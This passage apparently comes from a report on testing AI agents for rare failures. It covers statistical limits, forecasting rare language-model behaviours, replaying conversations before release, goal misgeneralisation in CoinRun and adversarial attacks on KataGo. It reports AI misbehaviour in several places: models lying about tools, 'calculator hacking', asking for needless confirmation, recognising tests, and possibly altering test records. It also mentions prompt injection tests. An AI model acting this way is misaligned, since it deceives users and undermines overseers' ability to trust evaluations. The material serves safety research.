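If the robot completes 3,000 deliveries without a failure, its makers can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most about once in 1,000 deliveries. That rate would still allow up to about 1,000 failures in a million deliveries.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. "95 percent confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. At 99 percent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/n. A single failure during the test raises the 95 percent limit to about 4.7/n. If the makers then repair the fault, they have a different robot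 and should strictly start counting again.

### Cars and aircraft

Human drivers in the United States cause few deaths per mile, which makes it hard to show that a self-driving car causes fewer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

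Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. More common failures require less testing. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to set a similar limit on their rate.

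NetChoice, an industry lobby group, reports in *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human* that the robotaxi company Waymo has since driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Even if none of those miles involved a death, the total is still short of 275 million. Waymo also drove these miles after deploying the cars without drivers, so they could not have supported the decision to deploy.

The targets for aircraft software are stricter still. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA, considered a program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. If the program handles K inputs per hour and each has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

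1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

At ten inputs a second, a mission contains 360,000 inputs, so p must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. One copy of a program that just met the target would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

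Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a program gets one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Some software agents fit this description, unlike flight control, because their developers can run thousands of copies at once and feed them work faster than customers would. Somebody still has to decide whether each run went well, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than the run itself.

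Another way to avoid a long test is to build the system from several parts and multiply their failure rates. For example, three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, the real rate is more than 300 times as high, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the weakness. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer who has two AI models check an agent's work and multiplies their error rates is also assuming that the errors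 are independent.

### What people believed before the test

The rule of three ignores everything the testers already knew. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics instead, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the rate and then watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is then

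t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running another thousand without failure. If its failure rate were at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance would be only 5 percent. The Bayesian answer is higher because it averages over all the failure rates that remain possible, giving most weight to rates below that limit.

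An observer who wants more confidence than the test alone supports must have it before testing starts. For example, Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours after a test of only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test.

Past products are one possible source of such a belief. If a company's method has produced n reliable programs in n attempts, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next program will also be reliable is

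(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier programs met their target, the estimated probability that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that it misses. Even this estimate assumes that the new program resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs, or can therefore calculate how much a new design should reduce confidence. The same problem arises when developers change an agent's training.

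One researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way defends the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. The researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety beforehand, so ignoring those precautions is unrealistic. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

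Testing and repairing a program has a similar limit. Frequent faults show up first, so later repairs tend to remove rarer faults and improve the program less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

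### Forecasting a failure before it happens

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a query once and give a harmful answer the next time. A test that asks each query once and records only whether the answer was harmful misses this risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, instead uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour. This shows how close the model came to failing on a query it refused, where the chance of a harmful answer might be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

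Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and collect a few hundred queries of the kind the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, this follows directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive words. Otherwise, sample hundreds of answers and count.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and fit a curve to them.
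4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve describes how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. If q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches, the method assumes

−ln q(n) = A n⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants that the fit supplies. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of q by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the highest of all is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 should reach 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should reach about 1 in 60. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced nothing. With 100,000 queries, the developer should expect at least one that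 works about once in 60 tries. (The real fit uses all ten of the highest points, not just two.)

The assumption has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and test whether it fits.

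The main test used 19 harmful questions about chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. The researchers used small sets of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets, for Claude models from 2024 and their untuned versions. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

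A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as correct if the true rate was 1 in 100. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed badly. The method underestimated the failure rate 34 percent of the time, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

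Most of these forecasts concerned one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that signaled the harmful information. Some of the larger query sets contained a query that produced the keyword more than half the time, although no test query had done so. The forecasts correctly predicted this in 75 percent of those cases.

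A model can also be risky without any query that works reliably. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied a developer's standing instructions to a model and had the model answer multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model may choose differently when it acts as an agent with real tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

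All of these forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Someone also has to specify the behaviour before its elicitation probability can be measured.

### Replaying real conversations

The queries in Jones and colleagues' tests came from a model that was trying to provoke harmful answers, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would meet them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a way to estimate this from real use. The full study is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and works as follows:

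1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Measure how often each listed misbehaviour occurs, and freeze these figures as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare.

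The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using another model to label the replies. They checked their forecasts against about 700,000 of the conversations, which came from GPT-5.4 after its release. They had registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts afterwards. No one on the team had seen the results when the forecasts were revised, so the comparison was blind, although the revised forecasts were made after the release.

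The researchers used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, as a baseline. They compared it with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the correct direction in 12 of these and the difficult prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, the simulation was correct 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

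The simulation also gives actual rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
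| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's prediction in the first row is impressive, as it forecast almost exactly that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking, a form of cheating in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search, would nearly disappear. Instead, calculator hacking more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

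The forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the study's main statistical test found no advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those changes matter most for a decision about release. However, nobody knows before the release which rates will change. A developer comparing the forecasts with GPT-5.2's measured rates would have expected eight changes of that size, but only five of those rates moved in the expected direction. The result of 12 out of 13 looks better partly because it compares one simulation with another, so errors common to both cancel out.

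To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real settings rather than from using old conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch in the software that generates replies, which they have since fixed. They could identify the fault only by comparing the simulation with real use.

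Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model is also less likely to recognise real conversations as a test and change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations as tests and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

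They also looked for signs that the model was thinking about being watched or graded. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of simulated ones, but in 76 percent of the tests for reward hacking. A test that most models recognise might still measure what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will cheat when working for ordinary users.

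These figures come from chat, where the next reply depends mainly on the text so far. An agent's next action also depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A third model then tried to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated record about 50 percent of the time. It did so 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had little information, and 49.5 percent when that model had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

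Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the old one. A novel strategy is such a case, so the simulated tools may respond less realistically to it, and an average over 120,000 mostly ordinary records would hardly show the difference.

### Failures that nobody has named

Measuring how often a model lies about its tools is easier than noticing that it has started doing something nobody has thought of. A labelling model can detect the lies by checking each reply against a description of the behaviour. To catch a new behaviour, an auditor has to see that something is wrong without knowing what to look for.

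The rule of three shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor recognises only a fraction r of the failures that occur. A test with no reported failures then limits the rate of *recognised* failures, rp, to 3/n, and the limit on all failures becomes

p ≈ 3/(rn)

If an auditor catches only half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If the auditor never recognises a certain kind of failure, r is zero for that kind, and a clean record sets no limit on how often it happens, however long the test.

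Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, or one in 35,000. At that rate, their 700,000 real conversations would contain about 20 examples on average, and almost certainly at least ten. They explicitly assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. It found none, which fits the prediction, but the conclusion depends on that assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

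The best evidence for the audit is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and found that it would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. This was a success, because no existing test covered it. But it is a single case, and the behaviour was common: OpenAI says it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 also shows that a team can discover and name a behaviour and still get its rate wrong by a factor of 21.

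Neither task can be done for very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends also trying to provoke failures deliberately. Those attempts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

### When the strategy is new

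Trials without failures can provide evidence about strategies that nobody foresaw. If the warehouse robot's makers define failure as touching a person, they can use 3,000 deliveries without a failure to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such accidents, whichever routes the robot takes. But like the earlier proof about collisions, this test would miss a blocked fire exit.

The trials also have to be independent. If all 3,000 deliveries took place in the same building, the makers have tested only one floor plan. A shortcut that exists in one building out of ten would probably not appear in that test, but the agent might then use it on every delivery in another building. For a strategy that depends on the layout, the number of buildings is a better value for n than the number of deliveries.

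Independence also fails if agents learn from one another. Suppose a hundred robots share a memory, and one discovers the trick of emptying aisles with boxes. The next day all of them may be using it. The failure rate before the discovery is little help in predicting the rate afterwards, because p is no longer the same for every trial.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts rely on a smooth curve, so they depend on the worst queries in use being more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. This assumption is reasonable when many phrasings each make a refusal slightly less likely, but less so for a strategy that works only under one condition, such as having access to a payment system. The probability that a query elicits such a strategy could be practically zero for every query in the test and close to one as soon as the condition is met. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that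 software in general fails because of specific combinations of events, not because some measurable stress gets too high.

Replayed conversations show what people asked the old model to do, but people may give a more capable agent new kinds of work and new tools. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. They also simulate only the next reply, because in early experiments they found no clear benefit from simulating more. One reply may be enough for chat, but an agent's plan can take hundreds of steps, and cheating may begin only midway, as it typically did in the *BenchShield* recordings.

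Developers can correct some of these errors by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to see how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. This bases the forecast on current use and can warn developers before the first failure, provided that someone has already thought of the behaviour to track.

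## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Failure counts and replayed conversations are useful only if the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situation, and a proof covers only a stated set of inputs.

Under such a shift, an agent may lose its competence. For example, the warehouse robot might drive into a shelf in the building with curved shelving. An agent may also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. If the boxes in every training building stood by the loading door, the robot may have learned to go to the door rather than to the boxes. In a new building where the boxes are elsewhere, it would still drive smoothly to the door.

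Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a badly chosen reward. The boat in CoastRunners scored well on its reward by circling, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on unfamiliar inputs even by the reward it was trained on.

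### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what they wanted. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

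A success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because the coin is often in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. That small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from partly learning to seek the coin.

During training, "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" all earned the same reward. To find out which wrong goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so anyone who used them to infer the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent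 would stop there.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run τ. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was a "device" that reacts to what it observes by fixed rules, with no goal. Each explanation gives the run a probability, averaged over the possible goals or the possible rules. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new situations is low and, on average,

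p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

They tried this on artificial runs in a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the runs that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for runs that imitated a policy that had memorised one path and was lost outside it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger problems, so for CoinRun they had to infer the goal from experiments like the one with the wall.

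More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. The failure was harder to remove in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese had usually been until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

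This remedy also depends on people knowing what to vary. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was consistent with either colour or shape being the goal, and a trainer who had never thought about the difference would have had no reason to vary them separately. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other situations.

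*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The paper also checks what the agent does when it scores poorly, to show that the low score comes from a wrong goal. In one game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and the critical levels have at most three chests within reach. An agent carrying more than three keys there is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

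### What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a policy's success on new situations can differ from its success on the situations people have already seen. Suppose a finished policy completes a share p̂ of n fresh levels, and its true success rate is p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 100,000 fresh levels and δ at 0.05, the two rates will be within about 0.4 percentage points of each other.

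Results on the training levels are weaker evidence, because training selected the policy for doing well on them. If it could have selected any of N policies, the simplest bound replaces 2/δ with 2N/δ. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. For 100,000 training levels, the bound then allows a gap of about 1,050 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. Sharper bounds exist, but a test on fresh levels is usually simpler.

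A statistical bound on an agent's success rate assumes that the levels used to compute it are independent and come from the same source as those the agent will meet in use. An agent that always runs right would do very well on fresh CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, and the bound would correctly imply similar success on more levels of that kind. If the coin is moved, the levels no longer come from the same source, so the bound no longer applies.

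A weaker guarantee still holds if the change is small. If a fraction d of the levels come from a new source and the rest are as before, the success rate can fall by at most d. Moving the coin in one level out of fifty can therefore lower the success rate by at most 2 percentage points, while moving it in every level could, under this bound, cause complete failure. To use the bound before release, engineers would need to know what fraction of the agent's work will be unfamiliar.

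### Wrong goals in language-model agents

Wrong goals are harder to demonstrate in language-model agents, because nobody can list all the situations in their training or name one goal that all of it rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a test of Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind, which had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask the user for any missing values. When an expression contained no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question. It seemed to have learned to ask at least once, rather than only when a value was missing. This is the same kind of mistake as running past the coin, though it only wasted a moment of the user's time.

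Longer tasks give such a mistake more time to do damage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, suggests that training on feedback may reward answers that look correct, and that a small difference between what is rewarded and what is intended can affect many actions before anyone notices. The safety report describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because the feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing, which makes it closer to CoastRunners than to CoinRun.

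One proposed remedy is to grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check steps one at a time. That evidence doesn't show that a grader would notice an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, in which every step may look reasonable.

An agent that remembers past jobs can also change after its release. *The Memory Trap* (2026) concerns language agents that overgeneralise from benign interactions. For example, an office assistant might see its user approve ten small refunds without comment, and then issue a large one without asking. The developer could not have tested that exact history, because it didn't exist before the release.

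### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest Go program with publicly available code. It learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead. Go programmers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

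Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent whose only purpose was to beat it:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats.
2. The opponent started with a random network, played against the frozen copy, and learned only from its own side of each game.
3. When the opponent looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it.
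4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as it started to win.

The first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing if a pass could still change the result, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

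They repeated the training against this patched KataGo, and the new opponent found a more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version without search and 95.7 percent of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo without the patch still lost 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training this opponent took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

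The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The opponent is a weak player that human amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this loop because they give each player only one number.

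A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick by studying the opponent's games, then used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that KataGo's network relies on patterns that hold for ordinary groups of stones but fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network has little chance to learn the exceptions. KataGo therefore plays these positions badly, although its goal is still to win.

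Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Anyone counting KataGo's losses to ordinary opponents would have correctly concluded that this failure was extremely rare, until people learned to cause it on purpose. An agent can have excellent average results and still have a weakness that only a deliberate search reveals.

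### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with circular groups. The old opponent soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and tried two other defences. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, a new attacker won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, but only 27 percent at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attacker's games to KataGo's training. Another attacker, which used a bigger, more oblong ring, then won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

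In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. KataGo ended up rarely losing to the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter of the computing that the defended program had needed.

The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it mostly combined information from neighbouring points and perhaps couldn't judge a large ring as a whole. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a new attacker beat it with another ring in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The convolutional network was therefore not the root cause, and the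 researchers now suspect self-play training.

The defences made attacks harder and required attackers to use more compute. They worked well against any fixed attack but failed because the next attacker could adapt. A person would see the different rings as much the same problem, but what KataGo learned about one didn't reliably carry over to the next.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a more promising network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But these estimates are based on 24 games from the original attack. Earlier defences had also done well against old attacks, and a newly trained attacker would be a much harder test.

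KataGo now has transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This is evidence that they play better in ordinary games, but it doesn't show that they can resist an attacker. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that added training examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

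In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The game was mainly a contest for territory, with no fierce fight in the middle.

### Searching for failures on purpose

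*Adversarial evaluation* tests an agent with the method behind the Go attacks. The evaluator trains or prompts a searcher to find situations in which the agent fails, rather than sampling ordinary ones. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) had already argued that standard testing is so inefficient at finding rare catastrophes that it can create a false sense of safety.

An evaluator who looks for trouble can sometimes still estimate how often it would arise in normal use. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet on one delivery in 10,000, and the robot hits something in 20 of 100 tests on a wet floor. Wet-floor collisions should then occur on about

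0.2 × 1/10,000 = 1/50,000

of deliveries. Ordinary trials would take about 50,000 deliveries to produce one such collision, and the targeted test took five. The estimate requires knowing how often the floor is wet, and it leaves out collisions with causes that nobody tested. For KataGo there is no comparable figure, because the opponent decides whether to build the ring.

Developers now automate much of red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a language-model agent misbehave. One model writes a request or plants a misleading document, reads what the agent does, and revises its attempt. An auditing agent can run a longer investigation by playing the user, simulating the replies of the agent's tools, and returning to a promising point to try a different continuation. Another model grades the records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a narrower test, AgentDojo, which checks whether instructions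 hidden in the material an agent reads can change its results or cause a security violation.

In these searches, an auditor has to rely on a judge's opinion of whether the agent misbehaved, so a long search may find the judge's mistakes instead of the agent's. The attacker in the Go research always received a correct reward, because a Go program can calculate who won.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that an attacker has little reason to look for a second flaw once one works, so it will probably find only one or two of many, somewhat arbitrarily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that addresses this with a "quality-diversity" search, which keeps a varied collection of failures instead of only the most effective one.

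A successful search for failures proves that one exists, with an example anyone can replay, but an unsuccessful search proves much less. After the nine-round arms race, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final KataGo. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096. The attacker from the arms race won 42 percent against the same program using sixteen times that many visits, so an evaluator with only the separate attacker might have wrongly concluded that a bit more search made KataGo safe.

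When a search finds no failures, it matters how much effort went into it. Finding the passing trick took about a thousandth of the compute used to train KataGo, but finding the first ring attack took about a seventh. If some failures of a large language model took as large a share of its training compute to find, only its developer would have enough compute to look for them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

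Developers can also accept that the agent will meet unfamiliar situations, and try to have it recognise them and ask an expert for help instead of acting. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this approach in CoinRun.

A typical detector scores each input for how much it differs from the training data. The score might be the distance to the most similar training example, or the amount by which several separately trained networks disagree. Engineers then choose a threshold above which the agent must stop. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. An expert who reviews over a hundred false alarms for every real one may soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

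The score also has to measure the right kind of difference. Every CoinRun level is new in some detail, so a moved coin, which changes only a small part of the picture, may not stand out. A detector that uses the agent's internal calculations may do no better, since an agent that has learned to run right has little need to track the coin.

Some failures occur in positions that look ordinary. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it expects to make up the loss by recapturing. The recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Wu notes in his comment that similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where they are harmless because the rule against repetition doesn't apply. A detector of unusual shapes would probably have missed this attack.

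A novel strategy on a familiar input, such as the warehouse robot's shortcut through the canteen, is even harder to detect. The detector computes its score from the input alone, so the score doesn't depend on which action the agent chooses.

If the robot had a camera, the detector might have reacted to the tables once the robot was among them. That can be early enough to prevent a collision with a diner, but it is too late if an agent's first unusual step is to send a payment. Engineers could instead score the input and the chosen action together, which might flag the canteen route before the robot set off. Such a detector would also have flagged move 37, and the high score would not have shown that the move was good.

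## Tests and explanations that the agent itself can influence

KataGo played the same way against a researcher as against an ordinary user, because the board position didn't show which one it was playing. A language-model agent reads instructions, file names and web pages, any of which may indicate that it is being tested, and it may then act differently from how it would in deployment. It can also affect the evidence afterwards by misreporting what it did or altering the record of the test.

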